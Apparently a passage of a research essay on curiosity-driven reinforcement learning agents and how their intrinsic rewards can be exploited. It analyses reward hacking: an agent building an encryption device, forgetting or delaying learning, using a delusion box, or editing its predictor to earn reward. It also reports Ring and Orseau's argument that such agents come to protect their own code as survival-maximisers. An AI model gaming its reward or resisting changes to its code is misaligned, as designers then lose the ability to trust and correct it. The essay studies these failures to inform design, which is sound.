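The agent can raise its reward far above 231 bits a day by changing keys more often, a possibility that Looks doesn't discuss. Suppose the device uses a new key for every 500 bits and shows each key before starting the next 500. Before the agent sees the key, the best description of the latest stretch adds about 487 bits, with 256 for the stored prefix and about 231 for the longer runtime. Once the agent has the key, the stretch adds only 256. Each stretch and its key take up 756 bits of sensor data, so a day holds about 11.4 million stretches, for a total reward of about 2.6 billion bits. That is about 30% of the maximum, and more than the perfect theory earned in the camera example. A logarithmic penalty for runtime therefore reduces the reward from the exploit but doesn't eliminate it.

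The first two cases also credit the agent with a program it could never run. A compressor that has to try 10⁷⁷ keys would never finish its test on the stored history. The third case is the realistic one, and Looks reaches the same view, noting that the theory is meant for agents with too few resources to search all the seeds.

The compressor must also be strong enough to use the key when it gets it. Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that a neural network can fail at this. They used rule 30, a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells and produces very disorderly patterns. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from a random starting row of 64 cells. The starting row completely determines the answer, just as a key does, but the models made no progress. A network that failed in this way would get no reward when the key was revealed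 at midnight.

With only eight updates, however, a network that saw the starting row first learned to predict the later row as well as is theoretically possible. When the order was reversed and the network had to predict the starting row from the later one, it remained worse than the theoretical optimum. The device needs a process like this, which is easy enough for the agent to run forwards but too hard for it to run backwards.

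### Would the agent know its own key?

An agent that builds the device presumably knows how it works, but the output can still surprise the agent if it didn't choose the key. A key it chose would be in its stored history, where the compressor could find it.

Yudkowsky's device avoids this problem by generating its keys internally, for example from electrical noise. The agent then knows everything about the device except 256 random bits. It can predict with near certainty that the day's data will shrink to almost nothing at midnight, but that doesn't help it predict any of the bits beforehand. A limited agent has to wait for the device to reveal the key, whereas an agent with unlimited computing power would work out the key from the first few hundred bits and earn very little from the rest.

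The agent would also have a reason not to open the device early. If it looked at the key in the morning, it could predict the rest of the day's data as they arrived and would lose nearly all its reward.

The theorem by Herrmann and Schmidhuber about long periods without progress would offer little protection. An agent that relied on it might stop watching the encrypted stream before midnight, but an agent that built the device knows when the key will be revealed. Even one that found the device by accident could learn to wait after a few evenings' rewards.

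### Is the fault in the objective?

Another reply is that compressing the environment may be a fine goal, and the problem arises only because the agent is part of the environment and can fill it with objects made to be compressed.

The reply is right that the agent needs certain opportunities, since an agent confined to an Atari game can't build an encryption device. But Rayhawk's version requires only a generator and an accessible seed, so the agent doesn't have to build anything. The agent also doesn't tamper with anything. Its sensors work, it calculates the reward correctly, and what it learns about the key is true. The objective ranks a day spent with the device above a day spent studying physics whenever both are available.

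A designer could reward the agent only for data that it didn't cause. This would exclude the device that Yudkowsky describes, but not a generator that someone else left running. It would also exclude most experiments, because a physicist who smashes particles together causes the resulting data, and so does a child who drops a cup to see what happens. The rule would need to distinguish data that an agent produces to learn about the world from data that it produces to collect a reward, but the number of bits saved is the same in both cases.

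### Weighting progress by importance

Looks proposes changing the objective. Under weighted compression progress, a designer decides in advance how much compressing each kind of data is worth. Progress on pseudorandom sequences would earn nothing, while progress on human faces or the knowledge in books would earn something. Looks thinks human interests already work like this, since people care about faces and personal relationships, and even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience.

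The proposal would stop an agent from staring at static, but it would be less effective against a device that hides its pseudorandom bits in the right kind of data, such as images of faces. Suppose the agent builds a machine that draws ten human faces a second, each taking 10,000 bits. A compressor with a good model of faces can predict 9,000 of those bits. The machine uses a secret key to choose the other 1,000, which determine details such as freckles and stray hairs. When the machine reveals the key, the agent saves 864 million bits on a day's images, a tenth of the maximum, and all of the savings count as progress on faces.

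Excluding this machine would require weights that depend on what the agent has discovered, not just on the kind of data. The designer would then need to judge whether a regularity is worth knowing, and a curiosity reward was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Weights fixed in advance can also be too strict, since they don't reward important discoveries in data that nobody thought to include.

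Looks also doesn't give a formula for the weights. If a predictor encodes each observation separately, the designer can multiply the bits saved on each by its weight. But a single program that describes the whole history doesn't have a separate length for each part. When one law shortens the records of both apples and planets, there is no obvious way to divide the saved bits between them.

Looks also suggests that people may prefer art that controls how fast they can discover its patterns. People tend to value a reward r that is t units of time away at roughly r/(1 + t), which makes immediate rewards disproportionately attractive and can lead them to use up a pleasure too quickly. Looks may be right about people, but the suggestion is no defence against the device, because a timer on the key would control the pace just as well.

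### Paying only for structure

A more principled change would be to pay for the patterns that the agent finds and not for the bits that it saves. Finzi and colleagues offer a measure that might serve, though they designed it for choosing training data and not as an agent's reward. Let X be the data and T a limit on computing time. Among all probabilistic models P that run within this limit, take the one that minimises

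|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the length of the model in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed for the data once the model is known. The length of this best model is the epiplexity of the data, S_T. The second term is their time-bounded entropy, H_T. Roughly speaking, S_T measures the structure that a limited observer can find in the data, and H_T measures what looks random to it.

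Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity. For L bits of output from a random seed, and an observer limited to polynomial time,

H > L − 2 − L·ε and S ≤ c + L·ε,

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test can have in recognising the output. Nearly all of the data count as randomness, which seems right for someone without the key.

The effect of revealing the key follows from the definition of epiplexity for an observer who already has some information. Once the observer has the key, the best model is a short program that runs the cipher. H falls from about L to almost zero, but S remains small because the program doesn't grow with the amount of data. A reward for reducing S + H, the total that compression progress is based on, therefore gives the agent almost L bits for the key. A reward for increasing S gives it at most about the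 length of the cipher program, and only once, because the agent keeps that program.

This result is limited because the theorem averages over all possible random seeds. If X is instead a single stream produced with a fixed key, the best model is a program with the key written into it. The definition requires this program to exist and run quickly, but nobody has to be able to find it. The stream then has an epiplexity of 256 bits plus the length of the cipher, even before the agent sees the key. That is still tiny for a day's data, but if the key changes every 500 bits, about half of the stream counts as structure. Whether the measure excludes the device therefore depends on whether the designer applies it to the random source or to a particular recorded stream.

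Estimating epiplexity in practice creates a bigger problem. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and estimate its information content from its losses. Their simpler method takes the number of bits the network needed to encode each piece of data when it first arrived, subtracts the number the trained network would need, and adds up the differences. They intend it for independent samples from a fixed source and say it isn't rigorous.

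Finzi and colleagues' faster method would give a badly wrong estimate for the device. Each encrypted bit takes one bit to encode when it arrives, but almost none once the model has learned the key, so the estimate for one day is about 8.64 billion bits. This is nearly the same sum as lifetime compression progress, and it gives the device the same reward. Finzi and colleagues also offer a slower method that encodes the trained model explicitly.

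Even a perfect measurement of epiplexity wouldn't determine which structure is worth learning. In the experiments with rows of cells, rule 30 produced randomness with no measurable structure. Rule 54, which is just as short, produced both randomness and structure, and the language models kept learning from it as training continued. An agent rewarded for epiplexity might therefore replace its encryption device with a machine that runs rule 54. It would then learn a great deal about the patterns in one row of cells. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity doesn't measure whether structure is relevant to any particular task.

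### Schmidhuber's response and the missing experiment

Schmidhuber doesn't appear to have answered the objection in print. He probably knew about it by 2010, since Looks thanks him and Rayhawk for helpful discussion. Yudkowsky's account doesn't include a reply, and MIRI's archive has no transcript of the talk.

In a later interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber discusses AI goals in general but doesn't mention encryption. He expects that once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give such systems many different goals, often in conflict with human goals. He thinks that which values count as good will then depend on which systems survive. This prediction about competition between AIs doesn't address what an AI with his own proposed goal would do.

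Schmidhuber's 2008 paper contains the start of a possible reply. He defines curiosity as a desire to create or discover data that are "non-random, non-arbitrary, regular" and surprising because their regularity was not yet known. Encrypted zeros are arguably arbitrary, which would exclude them. But his formula has no term for arbitrariness, and the device fits the definition in every other respect.

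The 2026 paper by Herrmann and Schmidhuber fits the device even better. They distinguish objects that are random, objects that contain a pattern of their own, and objects that allow a shorter description of the agent's existing record, and they count the last kind as the most interesting. A key is the extreme case, since its 256 random bits have no pattern of their own but shorten a stored record by billions of bits.

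No published experiment seems to report a trained agent that built such a device or learned to watch one. The argument against the objective relies on the reward formula and standard cryptographic assumptions, and it concerns what an optimal or very capable agent would do. Present methods may be unable to exploit the device. Many curious agents have a predictor that never re-encodes old observations, so they get no reward when the key arrives later.

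A small test looks possible in a grid world with a screen and a few rooms that contain ordinary regularities to learn. The screen would keep showing new rows of cells after eight steps of rule 30, and would later show the starting rows. The agent would need a compressor that goes back over its whole history. If the agent spent more and more of its time at the screen as it got better at maximising its reward, this would be the first observed case of the behaviour in the thought experiment.

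## Faking or postponing progress and deceiving the senses

An agent that watches an encryption device learns the key and achieves real compression. Other exploits earn progress rewards with less learning or none. An agent can move somewhere easier to predict, forget something and relearn it, or delay a discovery until it would compress more data. It can also replace its sensor data.

### Moving somewhere easier

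Suppose an agent's average prediction error is 1.0 in a noisy room and 0.1 in a quiet one, and it has nothing left to learn in either. If it measures progress as its previous error minus its current one, walking from the noisy room to the quiet one earns 0.9. Walking back loses 0.9, so a round trip earns nothing. But training often runs in episodes that start from the same place. If every episode starts in the noisy room, the agent can earn 0.9 each time by heading straight for the quiet one. If the designer counts negative progress as zero, the agent can earn 0.9 per round trip by pacing between the rooms, even without restarts.

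Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner described this problem in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). A curious robot that compares successive errors across all its activities seems to make progress whenever it switches from an unpredictable activity to a predictable one. Their solution was to divide the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and actions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. The robot starts with one region and splits any region that contains enough examples, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Progress in a region is the average of its earlier errors minus the average of its recent ones. If an unpredictable room with an average error of 1.0 and a predictable room with an average error of 0.1 belong to different regions, neither average changes when the robot walks between them, so it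 earns no reward for doing so.

False progress can still occur inside a region that mixes easy and hard situations. If both rooms are in one region and the agent goes from spending 80% of its time in the noisy room to spending 20% there, the region's average error falls from 0.82 to 0.28. Smaller regions reduce this effect, but each contains fewer errors, so chance affects its average more.

Schmidhuber requires testing the old and new compressors on the same history, which avoids the problem without regions but is slow. He leaves for future work the question of how to measure progress accurately without frequent tests on the entire history. Using regions is one substitute that takes less computation.

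### Forgetting and relearning

The same-history rule doesn't specify how to reward a compressor that gets worse. Suppose a compressor can describe a history in 500 bits, forgets a regularity so that the same history takes 600, and then learns the regularity again. If the reward is the old length minus the new length, the agent loses 100 bits and then regains them. On a fixed history, the rewards always add up to the first length minus the last, so a cycle that returns to its starting length has a total reward of zero. With discounting, this cycle produces a small net loss, because the later gain counts for slightly less than the earlier loss.

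If the designer instead replaces negative rewards with zero, so that the reward is max(0, a − b), the agent gets 100 bits of reward per cycle. Over a thousand cycles it collects 100,000 bits for a history that never took more than 600 bits to describe. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss this example, but his framework permits it, because he leaves open the function that compares a and b and calls a − b the most obvious choice. In his informal description, the agent gets a reward whenever the compressor improves, and he mentions no penalty for when it gets worse.

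Counting losses prevents the exploit only while the history stays the same length. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 bits each day, all explained by the same 100-bit rule, and learns the rule at the end of the first day. (This example isn't Schmidhuber's either.) If it forgets the rule overnight, the description of the first day grows from 100 bits back to 1,000, a loss of 900. The second day's data then take another 1,000 bits to store. When the agent relearns the rule, the whole record shrinks from 2,000 bits to 100, a gain of 1,900. The net gain is 1,000 bits, and the agent can repeat it every day. An agent that remembers the rule gains nothing after the first day.

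A designer could prevent both versions by keeping a copy of the best compressor so far and rewarding the agent only when a new compressor does better than that copy on the current history. On the second evening, the stored copy would already encode both days in 100 bits, so the agent would get no reward for relearning the rule.

Training a neural network on new data often overwrites what it learned from old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A curious agent whose predictor trains mainly on recent experience could therefore find an old room surprising again and earn a second reward for learning it. The closest observed case so far is the bug in *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* that changed the target network in every episode. But that bug made the old learning useless, and the agent's choices played no part.

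It is an open question whether any trained agent has learned to cause its own forgetting to earn reward. The behaviour would be hard to recognise, because an agent that returns to a half-forgotten room may be doing what its designer wants. To identify an exploit, researchers would have to show that the agent's choices made it forget, and that it forgot less when relearning brought no reward.

### Learning late

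Storing a copy of the best compressor doesn't stop an agent from increasing its reward by postponing learning. An agent that learns the same 100-bit rule at the end of the first day earns 1,000 − 100 = 900 bits. One that learns it at the end of the tenth day earns 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 bits, eleven times the reward for the same knowledge. Schmidhuber doesn't mention this incentive to delay, but it follows from the formula for the lifetime total.

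To exploit the incentive, an agent needs some control over when it learns. In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor trains in parallel with the controller, so the controller can't switch learning off, but it can avoid the observation that would reveal the rule, for example by leaving a textbook closed. To do this for the later reward, the agent has to expect a discovery without knowing what it is. It could learn to expect one if reading textbooks had often helped it compress its records before, and had saved more space on longer records.

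An agent that sets its own training schedule could earn much more by leaving its compressor untrained, staring at a blank wall all day while storing every bit uncompressed, and training the compressor at night. It would earn nearly 8.64 billion bits a day, about as much as with the encryption device. To repeat this daily, it would need an untrained compressor each morning, which the stored copy would prevent, but it could instead train only once, at the end of its life. A blank wall is worthless to a compression-progress agent only if the agent can't choose to postpone learning.

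Discounting limits how long waiting is worthwhile. If each day's delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, learning the rule at the end of day n is worth

γⁿ · (1,000n − 100).

| Daily discount factor γ | Best day to learn the rule | Value on that day (bits) | Value on day 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 475 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3,452 | 810 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36,567 | 891 |
| 1 (no discounting) | last day of life | 1,000 per day of life, minus 100 | 900 |

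The best delay is roughly 1/(1 − γ) days. A 10% daily risk of permanently losing the opportunity has the same effect as γ = 0.9. Practical agents usually discount at every step, so with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the incentive to wait lasts only about ten seconds after the rule starts to save more space than it takes up.

Such strong discounting also makes the agent neglect any discovery that takes a long time, since a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 1/20,000 of its undiscounted value. Schmidhuber's undiscounted objective gives slow research its full value, but it also gives the agent the strongest incentive to wait.

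Useful knowledge also gives some protection against postponement, because later discoveries depend on it. If an agent needs arithmetic to discover physics, postponing arithmetic delays everything that depends on it and may leave too little time to learn it all. This discourages postponement only if the delay would make the agent run out of time, because without discounting, a whole chain of discoveries is worth more at the end of the agent's life than at the beginning.

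### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that can replace their observations with ones they choose. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program d for the box. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ).

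At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can later program it to show anything, and the world outside the box has no access to the program.

Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents, which plan perfectly but differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that is part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
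| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Shows itself observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it has ruled out by a distant date, weighted by probability | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For r̄ = 0.5, that is two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because the value of its goal halves with every step. If the box could show it a successful outcome in 5 steps, while achieving the goal would take 15, a probability of about one in a thousand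 is enough.

For the prediction-seeking agent, the delusion box works like a portable dark room. The agent makes fewer mistakes discovering the box than it would learning how the whole world works, and it can then use the box to block every observation that might cause another mistake. Ring and Orseau note that the prediction-seeking and goal-seeking agents blind themselves by using the box, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and still see the rest of the world.

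The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a probability for every program that might be its environment. After a history h, ρ(h) is the total initial probability of the programs still consistent with what the agent has seen. Its utility is −ρ(h), measured at a fixed distance in the future, so it looks for observations that rule out as much of this probability as possible. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds that differ only in which of four lamps are lit, and each contains a box that the agent can program to show it a picture. Looking at the lamps reduces ρ(h) from 1 to 1/16. Programming the box to show four lamps leaves ρ(h) at 1, because the picture would be the same in all sixteen worlds.

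Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", because most of the arguments are not full proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that knows the true environment when it plans but still measures its utility with the original probabilities. They expect an agent that must learn about its environment to behave similarly.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gave a more intuitive reason, which is that an agent can't add new knowledge to the world because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

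The reason applies only to an agent that can compute everything that follows from what it knows. Ring and Orseau didn't consider agents rewarded for compression progress, but such an agent with limited computing power could program the box to encrypt the agent's observations and reveal the key later. The box would then be as useful to it as to the prediction-seeking agent.

In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent already receives the maximum reward from the box, so the only threat to its reward is a change to its code that stops it from using the box. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the optimal agent then behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking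 agent also protects its code, but survival alone doesn't bring it any knowledge, so it has to keep interacting with the world. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

### Knowledge-seeking in random worlds

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau presents an agent whose goal is to explore its entire world as well as possible, without a teacher to give it rewards. But the 2011 agent suited only deterministic worlds. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

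Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give formal definitions that show where the fault lies. Let ν be a possible environment, w_ν its probability, and ν(e) the probability it gives to a sequence of observations e when the agent follows a certain policy. The agent's overall forecast is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w_ν · ν(e). At the start of the agent's life, the two ways of valuing a policy are

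V_H = −Σₑ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

V_I = Σ_ν w_ν · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ (ν(e)/ξ(e)).

An entropy-seeking agent maximises V_H, its expected surprise. An information-seeking agent maximises V_I, the amount it expects to learn about which environment it is in. The difference V_H − V_I is the average entropy of the environments. When the environments are deterministic, that entropy is zero, so both agents maximise the same quantity.

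Suppose an entropy-seeking agent and an information-seeking agent each face two equally likely worlds, one with a red lamp and the other with a green lamp. Both worlds contain a fair eight-sided die. Looking at the lamp is worth 1 bit to either agent. Rolling the die is worth nothing to the information-seeking agent, but it is worth 3 bits to the entropy-seeking agent every time, so the entropy-seeking agent might never look at the lamp.

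Leike and Hutter also show that the entropy formula can go wrong without any random observations if the environment may end. In one example, the agent is in one of two equally likely environments and chooses once between two actions. Action α has a 0.1 probability of producing an observation, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β has a 0.5 probability of producing a 0 in either environment. If the chosen action produces no observation, the environment ends. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in, yet the formula gives α a value of 0.432 and β a value of 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations to add up to 1 corrects this, making α worth 1 bit and β worth nothing.

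Orseau proved that the 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a certain class of planning horizons. This means that the value of its policy converges to the highest possible value. According to Leike and Hutter's summary, both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent have this property in all deterministic computable environments.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the theory to random worlds with an information-seeking agent called KL-KSA, and proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Reward-seeking agents generally lack this ability. According to Leike and Hutter, a Bayesian agent with the same kind of prior eventually learns how well its own policy does, but need not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

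Orseau and his coauthors also showed that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps, such as a pit where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. Such a pit would suit a prediction-seeking agent just as a dark room would, but it has no value to a knowledge-seeking agent. In their toy experiments, KL-KSA behaved as they expected.

### When the predictor is part of the world

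Nobody can build the agents these theorems describe, because the forecast ξ averages over every environment in an enormous class and cannot be computed exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policies are "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell in general when it has done so. The convergence results also don't establish how long an agent takes to learn.

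A more important assumption is that the agent's mind is outside the environment. The agent receives observations from the world, but only evidence changes its probabilities. Orseau described this separation to Muehlhauser as dualist and said that real programs are part of the world and run on its computers. In further work, he and Ring let the environment read and rewrite an agent's memory, and found that the agent has difficulty detecting such changes in general.

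Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the same separation in AIXI, the idealised reward-seeking agent on which this theory builds. Using a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions, they set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways commonly alleged as a model of an agent inside its environment. Their results concern AIXI and don't show what a knowledge-seeking agent would do, but they are a reason not to assume that proofs about an agent outside its environment apply to one inside it.

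In the lamp example, a curious agent starts with equal probabilities for red and green, looks, and earns 1 bit of information gain. If it can then reset its probabilities to their original values, it can look again and earn another bit, and it can repeat this a thousand times. An agent that changes its beliefs only in response to evidence can't earn more than 1 bit on average from two equally likely possibilities, however often it looks. Information gain is never negative, so the reset doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless the designer adds a penalty. This repeats the forgetting cycle, except that the agent now edits its own predictor.

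Whether the agent would want to do this depends on how its designer defines its utility. The utility of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent depends on its original probabilities and its actual history, so looking at the lamp again after a reset rules out no further worlds. This protection can survive changes to the agent's beliefs as long as the agent still chooses its actions using the original utility function and its history remains intact. In Ring and Orseau's model of agents with changeable code, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code, so they haven't tested this protection on a realistic machine.

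Trained curious agents usually compute a reward at each step from the current state of their predictor and add up the results. If such an agent could edit its predictor, it could erase knowledge and earn reward for relearning it, because the sum would count relearned knowledge the same as new knowledge. Most current agents can influence their networks only through the observations they collect, which makes this exploit harder but doesn't remove the incentive.

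Hibbard (2014) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that designers can avoid self-delusion in agents by using model-based utility functions. Such a function evaluates the world as the agent models it, whereas an ordinary reward depends on the latest observation. An agent that knows it has programmed a delusion box to show four lit lamps would get no credit for the lamps, because its model includes the box.

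This approach is harder to apply to curiosity, because the reward measures changes in the model itself. The designer would need to define utility as agreement between the model and the real world, and the agent can estimate that agreement only by using its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But a curious agent starts with an inaccurate model by design, since its purpose is to improve that model.

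## Curiosity combined with a task: when exploration displaces the goal

An agent can neglect its task to pursue a curiosity bonus. This failure is more ordinary than programming a delusion box or editing its own predictor, which most trained agents can't do. How much it matters depends on how closely the bonus and the task reward the same behavior. Video games are convenient for testing this because researchers can train an agent on curiosity alone and track its score.

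### How well curiosity tracks the score

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on 48 Atari games. The agents beat random play in 70% to 75% of the games, depending on how they encoded the screen, though a figure caption in the same paper gives about 67% to 71% for most of training. Random play is a weak baseline, and the agents scored below it in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. In a few cases they seemed to be minimising the score.

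Learning agents usually receive a signal when a game ends. Because a reward for prediction error is never negative, this signal gives an agent a reason to stay alive whatever it is curious about, and in some games staying alive is enough for a high score. Burda and colleagues removed this hidden hint by withholding the signal, so dying only sent the agent back to the start.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks and scores by breaking them. Each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next bounce harder to predict, so scoring also produces novelty. In *Pong*, by contrast, a point ends the rally. The curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, and the researchers conclude that it was maximising bounces instead of points. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, reports in a blog post about this work that the agent tried to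 prolong the game even against the built-in opponent. With curious players on both sides, the same behaviour led to the rallies that broke the emulator.

In *Bowling*, the curious agent played better than agents trained on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI suspects that the agent was drawn to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the scoreboard worked as a noisy TV that happened to reward good bowling, and a curious agent would have no incentive to aim for strikes in a version without the flashing.

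Curiosity matched the game's goal best in *Super Mario Bros.*, where a curious agent discovered eleven levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Progress in this game means reaching new screens, whose details the agent can't predict in advance. The agent also explored much further when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. Stronger training therefore improved both the curiosity reward and the result that people wanted, with no sign of conflict between them.

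Burda and colleagues' explanation, that designers use novelty to lead players through a game, fits *Mario* and *Breakout*. They didn't test it by, for example, moving a game's points away from its new scenery.

Even where novelty leads to points, a curious agent may not keep collecting them. In their later paper on random network distillation, which rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations, Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* without access to the score. With the best settings, four of five runs reached a top score of 6,700, because picking up keys and opening doors leads to new rooms. But the agents didn't score highly every time, because they had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it had become familiar.

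### The weight at which the goal loses

Adding a curiosity bonus to the task reward, r = r_ext + β·r_int, can change which policy is best. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent can walk to a goal, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and collect 5 units of curiosity reward on the way. Or it can spend the whole episode in a gallery of changing pictures, which gives half a unit of curiosity reward per step, or 50 units in total. Without discounting, the goal is worth 1 + 5β and the gallery is worth 50β.

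| β | Value of the goal | Value of the gallery | Best option | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.50 | Goal | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Goal | 1 |
| 0.03 | 1.15 | 1.50 | Gallery | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 5.00 | Gallery | 0 |

The agent should abandon the goal once β exceeds 1/45, or about 0.022. Its task reward doesn't decline gradually as β rises but drops from 1 to 0 at that point. In general, if one policy earns E₁ from the task and I₁ from curiosity, and another earns less from the task (E₂) but more from curiosity (I₂), the second becomes better when

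β > (E₁ − E₂) / (I₂ − I₁).

A designer rarely knows any of these four numbers in advance, and they depend on details that seem harmless. If the episode lasts 1,000 steps, the gallery yields 500β and the threshold falls to about 0.002. A weight of 0.01, which was safe in short episodes, then keeps the agent in the gallery. A bonus that fades with familiarity is less dangerous, because the gallery eventually gives almost no reward at any β.

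An agent can also miss the goal when β is below the threshold, because it finds the curiosity reward first. Chen and colleagues built a small two-dimensional world with a spot at the top that gave a task reward of 1 per step. They placed red dots along a corridor at the bottom and changed their positions every episode, which kept the corridor novel. Over five runs, agents with a bonus from random network distillation did worse than agents with only the task reward. Standing on the spot may still have been the best policy under the combined reward, but an agent exploring the corridor might never discover it.

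The same researchers compared the methods on 61 Atari games. An agent with the bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurt in *James Bond*, where points are easier to find.

These results also give context for the earlier test by Burda and colleagues, in which an untuned bonus helped in four of five games. In the fifth, *Private Eye*, the average score fell from about 5,020 to 3,037. In *Venture*, one of the four, it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416. With three runs and no negative scores, this means only one run scored above zero. The researchers saw no large difference overall.

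### Dangerous objects and locked doors

The agent that jumped back and forth over a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* had both an exploration bonus and a task. According to Burda and colleagues, it also moved between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges, and agents did similar things in *Pitfall!*, another game with rare rewards. Once the agent had no more easy points to collect, the bonus led it to activities that could easily kill it.

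*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a version of the noisy-TV problem, but that may be too strong. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent is attracted to these moments because it has rarely experienced them. If so, the attraction should fade with practice, whereas a source of true randomness stays unpredictable.

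The same agent also failed in the opposite way, when the task reward displaced exploration. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. To get in, the agent must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent rarely stumbled on the solution. Raising β enough to make it save keys might also make it spend more time with the skulls.

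### Detachment and derailment

A bonus that fades can't hold an agent forever, but the fading can also keep the agent from returning to places it hasn't finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze, where everything is new, and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still give a reward, but the route to it no longer does, because it isn't new to the agent. The agent's neural network has probably also forgotten the way.

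*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) likewise attributes detachment to a distant reward combined with forgetting. Discounting adds to the problem because, with γ at 0.99, rewards in an unexplored area 300 steps from the start count for only about 5% of their value there. Letting the bonus grow back over time may not help, since *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that the agent could then keep repeating the same cycle.

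The other problem, derailment, affects an agent that does try to return to a place it reached earlier. Learning programs add random actions so the agent keeps discovering things, but these actions can ruin a long, precise route. If a route needs 100 correct actions, each has a 5% chance of going wrong, and any mistake is fatal, the agent completes it about once in 170 attempts.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore separated returning from exploring. Their program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one without random actions, and explores from there. The simplest version returns by resetting the game to a saved state. The program averaged about 43,800 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 11,500 for the best curiosity methods of the time.

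This large improvement doesn't show that detachment and derailment had held the earlier agents back, which the researchers offer only as a hypothesis. Their program differed from those agents in several ways, and being able to reset a game is a considerable advantage. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) isolated one component by comparing the same algorithm with and without exploration after reaching a goal. Agents that explored after reaching a goal visited more varied states and performed better, in both grid worlds and simulated physical control tasks. This supports exploring from the places an agent has returned to, but it doesn't measure how often other agents lose track of such places.

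### Tuning the bonus or phasing it out

Chen and colleagues tried several values of β, the curiosity weight, on a selection of Atari games, and none worked consistently. Making the curiosity and task rewards about equal in size helped a lot in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. The results were also hard to predict. *James Bond* is considered an easy game to explore, yet a large curiosity weight did better there than a very small one.

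Another option is to start with a large β and reduce it to zero. Only the task reward then remains, so the best policy is the right one by definition. But the agent must still have enough training time left to find that policy without the bonus.

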